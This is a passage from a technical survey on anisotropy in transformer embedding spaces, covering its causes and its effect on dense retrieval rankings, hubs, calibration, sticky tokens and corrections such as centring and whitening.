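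An offset in the queries could therefore be useful to the model, but it doesn't have to come from the hidden representations. BERT's average query is W_Q x̄ + b_Q, where x̄ is the average hidden representation and b_Q is a learned bias, so the bias alone could produce the offset. The experiment with the untrained layer shows that an offset can sharpen attention, but the only evidence that a need for sharp attention creates the offset is that the offset and sharp attention developed together in one model.

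### The Pythia models

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) reached the opposite conclusion from Godey and colleagues. They found that the large models in the Pythia family, a set of text generators released for research, have isotropic embedding spaces. They traced this to the models' final normalisation step, which changes during training in a way that favours isotropy. They also found that anisotropic models do not develop as earlier theories had predicted.

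The two studies used similar measures. According to its Ecosyste.ms listing, Machina and Mercer's code repository contains a script for the partition function, on which I(W) is based, and a fast method for computing cosines. A mean offset affects both measures.

The main difference between the two accounts is probably which layers they cover. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* counts a model as anisotropic if the average cosine similarity is high in at least one layer. Machina and Mercer's explanation applies only to the end of the network, and *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) lists their work among studies of last-layer representations. A model can be isotropic in its last layer and strongly anisotropic in earlier ones.

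The final normalisation step could produce this pattern. In Pythia, it rescales each vector to a standard size, multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight, and adds a learned bias. If the vectors share an offset before the bias is added, a bias equal to the negative of that offset centres them. Small weights can also shrink rogue dimensions. GPT-2 has the same kind of final step, yet random pairs of vectors from its last layer have cosine similarities close to 1, so having this step is not enough to prevent anisotropy. Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a normalisation step without a bias, so they cannot centre their vectors this way.

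Other measurements suggest that large Pythia models are not isotropic in every sense. As noted earlier, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that dominant directions grew stronger during the training of Pythia-2.8B. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked effective rank, another estimate of the number of directions in use, in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters (*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*). Representations collapsed rapidly in the first of three training phases, and later changes in their geometry did not all go the same way. Whether a Pythia model counts as isotropic therefore depends on the layer, the measure and the checkpoint.

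Separate input and output matrices cannot fully explain Pythia's isotropy, although several researchers, including Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, link the two. All Pythia models have separate matrices, but Machina and Mercer identify only the large ones as isotropic. Qwen3-8B also has separate matrices, but Holmström and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 between its hidden representations. In Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg's experiments, the separate output matrices of ordinary models also drifted far from the origin at high learning rates.

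Machina and Mercer showed that a transformer can learn to predict text well without an anisotropic last layer, which refutes the claim that anisotropy there is unavoidable. Their result is consistent with the finding that most transformers are anisotropic somewhere.

### Token frequency and the direction of gradients

The explanations so far mainly concern the mean offset, but Bernas and colleagues offer one for dominant directions. They assume that the vectors for similar uses of language lie close to a smooth, curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Such a surface is almost flat near any point, so nearby vectors differ mainly along the surface (in the tangent directions) and only slightly at right angles to it.

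On a circle of radius 1, a point 0.1 away from the starting point along the tangent lies about 0.005 off the tangent line, a ratio of 20 to 1. At a distance of 0.01, the ratio is 200 to 1. The closer together the vectors are, the more completely their differences lie along the tangent directions.

This affects what the model learns, because the gradient of a weight matrix W that multiplies an input vector x has the form

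∂L/∂W = g xᵀ,

where g is the error signal at the matrix's output. An update changes W only along the direction of x. If the inputs vary 20 times more along the tangent, the gradients there can also be about 20 times larger. The weights then respond more strongly to those directions, which makes later gradients favour them further. Bernas and colleagues argue that common tokens drive this process because their vectors are packed most tightly.

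Bernas and colleagues tested the assumption about common tokens by following rows of the token embedding matrix through the later checkpoints of several models. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the rows of common tokens stayed closer to their average position (distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of frequency). In the two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. These results are indirect support at best, because the theory depends on how much a token's vectors vary between contexts, not on how far its row moves during training. The distances were also not scaled by row length. If common tokens have shorter rows, as earlier studies cited in the paper found, their rows would move less even if all rows moved in proportion to their length.

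In their main test, Bernas and colleagues found the directions along which the hidden representations of each of ten models varied most in the first 30% of training, and used these to approximate the tangent directions. They then compared the squared size of the gradients along these directions with their squared size along an equal number of perpendicular directions. In the last layer of OLMo-1B, the squared size was 66 times as large along the high-variance directions as along the perpendicular ones early in training, and 27 times as large in the last 30%. In EuroBERT-610m, the ratio fell from 21 to 1.6. They conclude that anisotropy mostly takes shape early in training and then persists.

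The formula for the gradient makes large ratios like these almost inevitable. Even if the error signal g were unrelated to x, the average squared gradient along a direction would be proportional to the variance of x along it, so the directions with the most variance would have a high ratio whatever had caused the variance. The researchers kept the early directions fixed, so the ratios may have fallen over time simply because the model's main directions changed. The results are consistent with a feedback loop that preserves dominant directions, but they do not show that token frequency started it.

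### An experiment to separate the explanations

No published study varies the optimiser, the token frequencies and the sharpness of attention in the same model. A small experiment could do this by training GPT-2-like models of about 125 million parameters on the same text, with each model using one matrix for both input and output embeddings.

The first change would be to use Coupled Adam. The second would make token frequencies more even by splitting the rarest tokens into smaller pieces and giving each very common token several interchangeable copies, with one picked at random each time the token occurs. The third would limit how sharp attention can become. If all queries and keys have length 1 and the model multiplies their cosine by a fixed number s, one token can receive at most e^(2s) times the attention weight of another, or about 55 times for s = 2.

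The explanations make different predictions about hidden representations:

| Change | If drift of the matrix is the cause | If sharp attention is the cause | If frequency shapes the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled Adam | mean offset shrinks | mean offset stays | dominant directions stay |
| More even token frequencies | mean offset shrinks | mean offset stays | dominant directions weaken |
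| Limited attention sharpness | mean offset stays | mean offset shrinks | dominant directions stay |

Testing every combination of the three changes, with three runs of each, would take 24 small models. The measurements should include ‖μ‖ after scaling the vectors to length 1, and the participation ratio after centring, for every layer at regular checkpoints. Repeating the runs with separate input and output matrices would test whether drift reaches the hidden representations through the input matrix. If it does, applying Coupled Adam only to the output matrix should have almost no effect on those representations.

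To connect the result to search, the researchers would have to give every model the same contrastive training and measure its text embeddings before and after. If the differences between models disappeared, the original cause of the anisotropy would matter little for retrieval-trained models. An easier first step would be to measure hidden representations in the pairs of models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk already trained, since their published comparison covers only the geometry of the matrix.

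## Whether anisotropy changes rankings or only scores

Anisotropy can lower MRR@10 and nDCG@10 only by changing the order of the documents, which happens only if it raises some documents' scores more than others'.

### When the order survives

A mean offset leaves the order intact if it affects all documents equally. Suppose every vector is the mean μ plus a residual, and that all residuals have the same length ρ and lie at right angles to μ. For a query x = μ + r and a document y = μ + s, the products r·μ and s·μ are zero, so

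cos(x, y) = (‖μ‖² + r·s) / (‖μ‖² + ρ²).

Both ‖μ‖ and ρ are the same for every document, so the cosine is an increasing linear function of r·s. Centring leaves r and s, whose cosine is r·s/ρ², so it doesn't change the ranking.

For unit vectors with ‖μ‖² = 0.72, roughly the value for multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the raw cosine is 0.72 + 0.28c, where c is the cosine after centring. Documents with c = 0.5 and c = 0.1 get raw cosines of 0.86 and 0.75. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.11, but the first document still ranks higher.

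By the centring formula, only the documents have to meet these conditions. If the documents have unit length, the two conditions reduce to the single requirement that every document has the same inner product with μ. Real documents never meet this requirement exactly, so the effect on rankings depends on how much y·μ varies compared with the gaps between scores.

The guarantee covers only the mean offset. As the earlier whitening example showed, dominant directions can affect the order even if μ is zero.

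### Why documents near the mean gain

The order can change as soon as the residuals differ in length. Let μ = (10, 0, 0) and take three vectors:

- the query, μ + (0, 1, 0)
- document A, a generic text, μ + (0, 0, 0.5)
- document B, a text on the query's topic, μ + (0, 4, 0).

The query's raw cosine is 0.994 with A and 0.961 with B, so A, the generic text, ranks first. After centring, the cosines are 0 with A and 1 with B, and the order reverses.

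B loses because its long residual turns it away from μ. B is about 22 degrees from μ, the query 6 degrees and A only 3, so the query is closer in angle to A. More generally, if μ is long compared with the residuals and at right angles to them, the raw cosine ranks documents approximately by

r·s − ‖s‖²/2.

Ranking by this quantity is the same as ranking by the Euclidean distance between the residuals r and s, nearest first. In the example, those distances are 1.1 for A and 3 for B. With a large offset, cosine similarity therefore ranks documents by this distance, which penalises documents with long residuals.

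Centring is not always better, because cosine after centring ignores the length of the residual. If A were μ + (0, 0.01, 0), it would tie with B at a centred cosine of 1, even though A's residual is so short that its direction might be noise.

A proof by Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, explains why documents near the mean gain across many queries. Take two documents, h and l, with h·μ greater than l·μ. For a random query x whose average is also μ, the average difference in their scores is

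E[h·x − l·x] = (h − l)·μ,

which is positive. If the differences are spread symmetrically around this average, h beats l for more than half of all queries, whatever the queries are about. After centring, the average difference is zero and neither document has a head start.

The proof applies to cosines if the vectors have unit length. In a search system, the relevant mean is the queries' mean, which can differ from the documents' mean. Subtracting only the documents' mean may therefore leave some of the advantage.

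Suzuki and colleagues tested centring on 1,000 artificial unit vectors in ten clusters. Before centring, 22.7% of a vector's ten nearest neighbours came from its own cluster, and vectors slightly closer to the mean than the rest appeared in far too many neighbour lists. Centring raised the share to 31.6%. In a collection of Reuters news texts, it raised the share of neighbours from the same class from 38.4% to 41.0%. A mean offset can thus change which items are nearest, but the effect in the real collection was modest.

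### Thresholds and calibration

The harm to scores is much easier to show. Some systems act on the value of a cosine rather than its rank. For example, a semantic cache reuses a stored answer if a new question is similar enough to an old one, and deduplication software merges two texts if their cosine passes a threshold.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six embedding models on the 1,379 test pairs of STS-B. All six ordered the pairs about equally well, and their rank correlations with human ratings were between 0.81 and 0.86. But a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base. It accepted 82.6% with e5-base-v2, even though that model had the highest rank correlation. People rated only 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

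A system can correct the scores without changing the vectors by mapping each cosine to the rating that people would give on average, which is called calibration. Tacheny tried three kinds of mapping, including isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases. Suppose pairs with cosines of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 have human ratings of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The rating falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as the cosine rises, so isotonic regression replaces both ratings with their average and returns 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8.

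The method can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two pairs. In the experiment, the ties it created changed the rank correlations by at most 0.0007. The other two methods, a sigmoid and a similar curve with three parameters, always increase, so they left the order unchanged.

Before calibration, people rated only 29.6% of the pairs that e5-base-v2 scored at 0.8 or higher as highly as the model did. After calibration with isotonic regression, the share was 85.9%. Across all models and methods, calibration raised the share from between 29% and 73% to between 79% and 86%. These results are strong evidence that the inflated scores of such models are mostly a matter of scale.

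The calibrated values were too low on two datasets with different rating instructions. For three of the six models, they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines. The models' values were still much closer to one another than before calibration, so calibration is useful for replacing one model with another, but an application needs ratings that match the definition of similarity it uses.

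Distorted scores can also distort rankings if a system combines them with other scores. Suppose a search engine adds the cosine to a keyword score. Document A has a centred cosine of 0.9 and a keyword score of 0.2, while B has 0.5 and 0.4. With centred cosines, A wins by 1.1 to 0.9. If an offset turns each cosine c into 0.72 + 0.28c, B wins by 1.26 to 1.17. The offset keeps the cosines in the same order but cuts their weight in the total to 28% of what it was. Calibrating the cosines or changing their weight would fix this.

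### Hubs

A document that gains for every query can become a hub, an item that appears among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) count how often each item appears in the lists of k nearest neighbours and measure the skewness of these counts. Skewness is zero if the counts are symmetric around their average and large if a few items have very high counts.

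For 10,000 random points from a normal distribution, compared by Euclidean distance, the skewness rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 19.2 in 100. The same kind of data had no noticeable hubs under cosine similarity. The distribution was centred on the origin, so its points covered all directions evenly and none was more central than the others. This suggests that hubs in cosine search usually form only when points are spread unevenly across directions, which makes anisotropy a likely cause.

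*When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) studies how to keep out documents that attackers design to be hubs. In the five encoders it examines, the mean cosine between the average query on a single topic and the average of all queries ranged from 0.47 to 0.96. Moving a document towards the queries on one topic therefore tends to move it towards queries in general.

*Hubness, Not Anisotropy, Drives Cross-Lingual Retrieval Asymmetry in Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) makes the strongest claim on the other side. It tests five commercial-grade encoders on 6,518 idioms and proverbs in English, Bangla, Hindi and Arabic. The outcome is reciprocity, which means that if an English proverb's nearest neighbour in Hindi is a certain text, that text's nearest neighbour is the English proverb. In a regression on several geometric properties, hubs explained 30.2% of the variation in reciprocity that the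 other properties left unexplained, and anisotropy explained 0.3% (partial R² of 0.302 and 0.003).

These numbers do not rule out anisotropy as a cause of ranking failures. If anisotropy harms reciprocity by creating hubs, a regression that includes hubs will show almost no separate effect of anisotropy. The link between hubs and reciprocity is also partly arithmetic. An item that is the nearest neighbour of 50 queries can have only one of them as its own nearest neighbour, so at least 49 of the 50 relations cannot be reciprocal. Reciprocity also differs from relevance, because a search engine can return the right document for a query even if the document's own nearest query is a different one.

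The same work tested a correction called CSLS (cross-domain similarity local scaling), which closed 63.5% of the gap between the worst and best reciprocity. CSLS replaces the cosine with

CSLS(x, y) = 2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y),

where r(x) is the query's average cosine with its k nearest documents, and r(y) is the document's average cosine with its k nearest queries. For a given query, r(x) is constant, so only r(y) can change the order. Suppose document A has a cosine of 0.80 with the query but averages 0.82 with its nearest queries, while B has 0.78 and averages 0.70. Leaving out r(x), A scores 1.60 − 0.82 = 0.78 and B scores 1.56 − 0.70 = 0.86, so B moves ahead.

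CSLS and centring are closely related. If k covered all the queries and all vectors had unit length, r(y) would be the document's inner product with the mean of the queries. CSLS would then rank documents by x·y minus half of that product, whereas subtracting the mean from the query would subtract the whole product. With a small k, CSLS compares each document only with the queries closest to it, so it can also correct for hubs within one topic.

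Centring can miss such local hubs. In *Localized centering*, Hara, Suzuki and colleagues found that centring does not work for hubs that arise because a collection is large, and proposed a local version that does. For search between media, such as finding images from text, *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that using queries to rescale scores works better than centring.

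The main practical obstacle to using CSLS is that it needs a representative set of queries. *MINER* (2026), which applies it to image search with k = 10, computes the correction from all the queries in the test set at once. A live search engine would have to use past queries. The choice of k seems to matter less, since results were nearly the same for k of 5, 10 and 20.

Fewer hubs do not guarantee better results at the top of the list. In *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of embeddings of words that describe piano performances, a different correction reduced hubs in almost every model, but precision fell for result lists shorter than the neighbourhood size used in the correction. Some hubs may appear in many result lists because they suit many queries.

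### Long texts that cover several topics

A long document can rank badly because its embedding mixes several topics. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that such mixing is what makes anisotropy harmful. They define the semantic shift of a text with k sentences as the product of two quantities:

- the sum of the cosine distances (1 minus the cosine) between successive sentences
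- the average cosine distance over all pairs of sentences.

If three sentences have distances of 0.2 from one to the next and 0.4 between the first and last, the consecutive distances sum to 0.4 and all three distances average about 0.27. The shift is the product of these, or about 0.11. Because it includes a sum, shift grows with the number of sentences as well as their variety.

Averaging varied sentences moves the result away from each of them. If C is the average cosine distance between k unit-length sentence vectors, the average distance between these vectors and their mean is

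1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k).

For ten sentences, this distance is 0.05 if C is 0.1 and 0.26 if C is 0.5. Real models encode the whole text at once, but the pattern still held when Gao, Xu and colleagues embedded joined sentences with five models. Rank correlations between the two distances ranged from 0.82 to 0.99.

Mixing and anisotropy can make each other worse. Take unit vectors with ‖μ‖² = 0.72 again, and suppose a document's embedding averages ten sentences on unrelated topics. As with averaged token vectors, the offset survives, but the squared length of the residual drops from 0.28 to 0.028. The cosine with an unrelated query is then about

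0.72 / √(0.72 + 0.028) ≈ 0.83,

compared with 0.72 for an unrelated document on a single topic. A relevant single-topic document with a centred cosine of 0.3 scores only 0.80, so it ranks below a mixture that has nothing to do with the query. Without an offset, the unrelated mixture would score about 0. Mixing would still dilute a relevant sentence, but it would not systematically promote irrelevant documents.

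Gao, Xu and colleagues tested the effect on retrieval by lengthening the sentences of two collections, scientific abstracts and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They repeated each sentence or joined it with either the following sentences or random ones. They then used 1,000 of the original sentences as queries and checked whether the nearest neighbours stayed the same.

Repeating a sentence up to ten times preserved the top result in about 98% to 100% of cases with both e5-large and all-mpnet. Random sentences had an average cosine of about 0.75 in e5-large and about 0.16 in all-mpnet. High cosines alone did not hurt retrieval here, although a text made of copies of the query is easy to match.

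Joining different sentences had a much larger effect. For the bge-large model on the abstracts, the share of queries with the same top result fell from 72% with two successive sentences to 42% with ten. With random sentences, it fell from 72% to 57%.

Some of this drop comes from the scoring. In both versions, each sentence appears in about ten of the ten-sentence texts, but only the text that begins with it counts as correct, so a system could return another text that contains the query word for word and still be marked wrong. Random mixing also creates more semantic shift than joining successive sentences, yet it harmed the top result less. The experiment therefore shows that long mixed texts change the neighbours, but it doesn't show how much less relevant the results become.

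### Concentration of distances

Another proposed explanation for poor rankings is the high number of dimensions. The squared Euclidean distance between two random vectors is a sum of d terms. If the terms are independent, the average distance grows in proportion to √d, while the standard deviation of the distances hardly changes. All distances therefore become nearly equal relative to their size. The spread of cosines also shrinks, to the 1/√d derived earlier.

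Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, simulated 500 random points in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the gap between the best and second-best cosine shrank, and small disturbances changed the list of nearest neighbours more often. In a simplified simulation of a system that retrieves passages for a language model, the system also retrieved relevant items less often.

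These simulations are weak evidence of how serious the problem is in real search, because their random points have no topics, whereas training places related texts much closer together than unrelated ones. For isotropic vectors, the highest cosine between a query and a million unrelated documents is only about 0.17 in 768 dimensions and about 0.09 in 3,072. A relevant document with a cosine of 0.5 would stand out in both cases, and more clearly in the larger space. A smaller gap between scores is also not necessarily less stable, because the effect of a random error of fixed length on the scores shrinks too, as 1/√d.

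Concentration, in which distances become nearly equal, is distinct from anisotropy. Dominant directions widen the spread of cosines, so whitening a collection increases concentration. Concentration also differs from hubness, as Radovanović and colleagues stress, because distances can be nearly equal without the same items being nearest to every query.

### Tokens that pull texts towards the mean

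Inserting a "sticky token" into a sentence several times moves all the sentence's cosines with other sentences towards the same value, usually near the average cosine between the model's token embeddings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, searched the vocabularies of 40 embedding models for such tokens. In Sentence-T5-base, the Romanian word "lucrarea" pulls cosines towards about 0.8.

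Researchers found 868 sticky tokens. About 7% were special markers, such as those for the start or end of a text, and about 22% contained characters from outside the standard English alphabet. In Sentence-T5-base, the tokens received an unusually large share of the attention in the middle layers, which may be how they outweigh the rest of the text.

The table shows retrieval scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two scientific collections before and after inserting ordinary or sticky tokens into the texts.

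| Model | Collection | Original | Ordinary tokens | Sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-base | NFCorpus | 28.6 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| Sentence-T5-base | SciFact | 45.8 | 44.6 | 26.8 |
| E5-base | NFCorpus | 37.1 | 37.2 | 37.0 |
| E5-base | SciFact | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| UAE-Large | NFCorpus | 37.6 | 37.7 | 37.8 |
| UAE-Large | SciFact | 73.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 |

Sticky tokens clearly damage rankings in Sentence-T5-base but barely affect the other two models. E5 models have high cosine similarities between random pairs, so a large offset alone does not make a model vulnerable. Inserting the tokens repeatedly is a severe test, because most of them seldom occur several times in an ordinary text. The problem is more likely in collections with leftover markup, badly decoded characters or deliberately planted text.

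### Finding the problem in a given collection

A search engine operator can check whether anisotropy changes rankings or only scores by using a sample of real queries and the stored document vectors. The simplest test is to run the queries with and without centring the vectors. If the top ten results stay the same, the mean offset affects only the scores, and calibrating them is enough. If the results change, the operator needs relevance judgements to tell which list is better.

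| Possible problem | Measurement | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated scores | cosines of random pairs | many unrelated pairs pass the threshold |
| Offset that changes the order | top ten with and without centring | the lists differ |
| Hubs | how often each document appears in a top ten | a few irrelevant documents appear again and again |
| Mixed long texts | search over separate passages | a relevant passage ranks high but its whole document does not |
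| Concentration | top ten for reworded queries | small changes in wording replace relevant results |
| Sticky tokens | new embeddings without the suspect tokens | cosines with the mean fall sharply |

The next step in diagnosing hubs is to compare each document's count to its inner product with the average query. If the two rise together, the hubs probably come from the offset, and centring should help. If they don't, the hubs are more likely local, and CSLS is the better candidate. Free software such as *scikit-hubness* (2019) can measure hubs and apply several corrections.

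Published cut-offs for hubness can mislead when a collection has far more documents than the queries return results. *Are we describing the same sound?* treats hubs as significant if the skewness exceeds 1 or the Robin Hood index exceeds 0.25. The index is the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to be reassigned for every item to appear equally often. But 1,000 queries with ten results each fill only 10,000 places. In a collection of a million documents, at least 99% of documents get no place, so the index is at least 0.99 even if no document appears twice. A fairer baseline is the index obtained by filling the same number of places at random.

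Several problems can occur together. A long document on mixed topics may lie near the mean and therefore become a hub, which would place it in three rows of the table. Embedding its passages separately would show whether the mixed topics are the cause. If the passages do not appear for unrelated queries, the document needed splitting, and correcting every vector in the collection may be unnecessary.

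## Whether correction improves retrieval

Correction greatly improves search with models without retrieval training, but the evidence is mixed for retrieval-trained models. For these models, removing the mean direction usually helps slightly, while full whitening lowered scores in most 2026 tests but raised them in a 2022 study.

### Re-ranking with ColBERT and RepBERT

In the 2022 study *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, Euna Jung and colleagues trained two BERT-based search models, ColBERT and RepBERT. ColBERT compares texts token by token, whereas RepBERT adds up a text's token vectors to get a single embedding. The researchers then either whitened the vectors or passed them through one of two flows (NICE and Glow), which are invertible networks like the one in BERT-flow. Both models re-ranked documents, meaning they sorted a limited list of candidates instead of searching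 the whole collection.

The tests used three collections: MS MARCO, with questions from a web search engine; Robust04, with about 520,000 mostly news documents; and ClueWeb09b, with 50 million web pages. The table gives nDCG@10 scores. For RepBERT, it gives the score from the better of two ways of applying each correction.

| Model | Collection | Uncorrected | Whitening | Better flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
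| ColBERT | MS MARCO | 0.590 | 0.630 | 0.638 |
| ColBERT | Robust04 | 0.402 | 0.423 | 0.412 |
| ColBERT | ClueWeb09b | 0.288 | 0.301 | 0.305 |
| RepBERT | MS MARCO | 0.330 | 0.406 | 0.398 |
| RepBERT | Robust04 | 0.344 | 0.373 | 0.371 |
| RepBERT | ClueWeb09b | 0.193 | 0.237 | 0.233 |

Whitening raised ColBERT's scores by 4.7% to 6.8% and RepBERT's by 8.5% to 23.3%, and all six gains were statistically significant over three training runs. But RepBERT with whitening still scored lower than ColBERT without it on every collection.

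The two ways of correcting RepBERT were to transform the token vectors before adding them up, or to transform the finished text embedding. For whitening, these are closer than they look. Whitening subtracts a mean and multiplies by a matrix, so averaging n whitened token vectors x₁, …, xₙ gives the same result as applying the token transformation to their average x̄:

(1/n) Σ (xₜ − μ)UΛ^(−1/2) = (x̄ − μ)UΛ^(−1/2).

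The two versions of whitening differ mainly in whether they compute the mean and covariance from tokens or whole texts. Token statistics worked better on Robust04 and ClueWeb09b, and text statistics worked better on MS MARCO. Whitening with text statistics raised the Robust04 score by only 0.8%. Jung and colleagues suspect that query length explains the difference, because MS MARCO queries tend to be full sentences, while queries in the other two datasets are short strings of keywords. One possible mechanism is that RepBERT adds token vectors without dividing by their number, so the mean vector computed over long documents and short queries would be far too long to subtract from the vector for a three-word query.

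More isotropy did not reliably bring a larger gain in retrieval. On MS MARCO, whitening reduced the average cosine between ColBERT's token vectors from 0.22 to 0.01 and raised nDCG@10 by 6.8%. NICE raised nDCG@10 by 5.4%, even though it only reduced the average cosine to 0.19 and barely changed the partition-function measure I(W) (from 0.61 to 0.64).

### The same models on unfamiliar collections

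Jung and colleagues also trained each model on one collection and tested it on another, in all six combinations, fitting the corrections only on the training collection. The best correction raised ColBERT's nDCG@10 by 5% to 25%, and RepBERT's by about 6% to 39%. The largest gains came from training on MS MARCO and testing on Robust04, where ColBERT rose from 0.343 to 0.412 with whitening and 0.429 with Glow, and RepBERT rose from 0.216 to about 0.30 with either.

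With correction, the ColBERT trained on MS MARCO scores 0.429 on Robust04, slightly above the 0.423 of a corrected ColBERT trained on Robust04 itself. The researchers stress its larger lead over the uncorrected Robust04 model, which scores 0.402, but that lead is less remarkable because only one of the two models is corrected. The Robust04 model was also trained on only 7,500 examples, compared with 372,000 for MS MARCO. On ClueWeb09b, which has 4,500 training examples, the MS MARCO model was slightly ahead even without correction (0.296 against 0.288).

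RepBERT's results suggest a more serious problem with the baseline. On the MS MARCO test, it scored 0.330 when trained on MS MARCO and 0.347 when trained on ClueWeb09b, a different collection with about an eightieth as many training examples. Since the larger and more relevant training set didn't improve its score, the model probably hadn't learned the task well. Whitening may have made up for this poor training, so the 23% gain on MS MARCO is a poor guide to what it would do for a well-trained retriever.

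### Removing the mean direction from 38 models

Ren and colleagues ran the broadest test on models that people use for search. They projected the mean direction out of the embeddings of 38 models and compared scores before and after on up to 182 retrieval tasks per model. They counted a model as improved if its t-statistic, the average change divided by its standard error, was above 2, and as declined if it was below −2. Retrieval improved in 22 models, stayed about level in 12 and declined in four.

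All five models in the Snowflake Arctic Embed family improved, and they contributed about 80% of the total effect on a measure that accounts for the size of the change. Of the other 33 models, 17 improved, 12 stayed level and four got worse. Excluding the Snowflake models lowers the average t from 2.99 to 1.99.

A t-statistic shows how consistent a change is, not how large. The paper's second statistic, nΔ/s, can be used to estimate the size. Here n is the number of tasks, Δ is the average change, and s is the standard deviation of the model's uncorrected scores across tasks. Dividing the statistic by n gives the average change as a share of s. The last column of the table gives this change in points out of 100, assuming s is 25 points, so those values are approximate.

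| Model | Length of μ | t | Change as share of s | Points if s = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | 9.5 | 50% | 12 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 8.0 | 7% | 1.7 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 5.5 | 2% | 0.5 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 3.6 | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| sentence-t5-large | 0.81 | −4.4 | −1.4% | −0.4 |

Outside the Snowflake family, then, a typical gain is probably around a point or less, even where it is very consistent.

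The Snowflake models gained so much that the correction seems to have fixed a fault, since a retriever with normal scores would not have this much room to improve. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, the correction added 0.58 to the score of snowflake-arctic-embed-m, so the uncorrected score was at most 0.42. By comparison, E5-base scored 0.72 on SciFact in the study of sticky tokens. All five Snowflake models gained between 0.26 and 0.46 on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two documents to answer. Perhaps the researchers left out an instruction that these models need before each query, or used some other wrong setting, but this is a guess.

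The length of μ is a poor guide to which models benefit in retrieval. The average t-statistics without the Snowflake models, calculated from the paper's results for individual models, are:

- 2.3 for the two models with μ shorter than 0.3
- 1.4 for lengths between 0.3 and 0.6
- 1.2 for lengths between 0.6 and 0.75
- 2.6 for longer ones.

For classification, by contrast, the benefit grew steadily with the length of μ. Length was a poor predictor of the benefit for retrieval. E5-small (0.86) got slightly worse with the correction, while E5-base (0.84) clearly improved. The researchers deliberately added models with a long μ, which may therefore have distorted the retrieval count less than the classification count.

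### Stronger corrections on five retrieval models

Ren and colleagues then compared several corrections on five of the models. All the corrections used the same 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, so the covariance for whitening came from a large sample. The table shows changes in the average score, in points out of 100.

| Model | Projection | All-but-the-Top, 2 directions | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
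| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | +0.62 | +0.71 | −5.18 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | +0.69 | +0.92 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | +0.23 | +0.10 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | +0.08 | +0.06 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.64 |

Removing one or two directions slightly helped the models with the longest μ, while whitening hurt all five models. Removing a random direction changed the averages by at most 0.03 points, so the small gains depend on which direction the correction removes.

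These averages combine retrieval with classification and other tasks, and retrieval seems to have had limited weight in them. The comparison includes only tasks that all nine tested methods completed, between 333 and 462 of the 737 eligible ones. Whitening often ran out of memory on the largest tasks, which are typically those with search collections.

In the 38-model test, projection raised the Snowflake model's score by more than 10 points on 59 tasks, with an average gain of 23 points across those tasks. If the five-model comparison had included all 59 with the same gains, they alone would have raised the average by about 4 points. The average rose by only 0.69 points, so most of those tasks were probably left out of the comparison or had much higher scores before projection.

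Centring without the final rescaling to length 1 changed the averages by at most about 0.15 points, compared with up to 0.59 for ordinary centring. Cosine ignores length, so the two versions give identical results on any task scored by cosine. The difference must come from classifiers and other methods that are sensitive to length. The comparison is therefore good evidence against whitening as a default for embeddings that serve many purposes, but weaker evidence about search.

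### Clinical documents

Mikkelsen, in *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (2026), tested whitening on retrieval alone, using models with and without retrieval training. The documents came from three collections of 100 each: medical transcriptions, published case reports, and clinical notes written by a language model. GPT-4o wrote a keyword query and a natural-language query for each document, and only that document counted as a correct result.

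The study used a form of whitening called ZCA, which rotates the whitened vectors back towards their original axes. Rotation leaves all cosines unchanged, so ZCA produces the same rankings as the whitening described earlier. Mikkelsen fitted the transformation on 80 documents, tested it with queries for the other 20, and repeated this until every document had been in the test set. The table gives MRR@10 for all 13 configurations, averaged over collections and query types.

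| Configuration | Retrieval training | Uncorrected | Change with whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | no | 0.229 | +0.207 |
| BERT-base | no | 0.250 | +0.200 |
| BioBERT | no | 0.396 | +0.196 |
| BioMistral | no | 0.424 | +0.161 |
| Phi-3-mini | no | 0.523 | +0.160 |
| E5-Mistral, last token, instruction | yes | 0.318 | +0.304 |
| E5-Mistral, average, no instruction | yes | 0.663 | +0.066 |
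| BioLORD | yes | 0.798 | −0.021 |
| MedCPT | yes | 0.816 | −0.045 |
| Nomic | yes | 0.862 | −0.051 |
| Nomic, no prefixes | yes | 0.867 | −0.049 |
| BGE-base | yes | 0.872 | −0.046 |
| GTE-base | yes | 0.879 | −0.050 |

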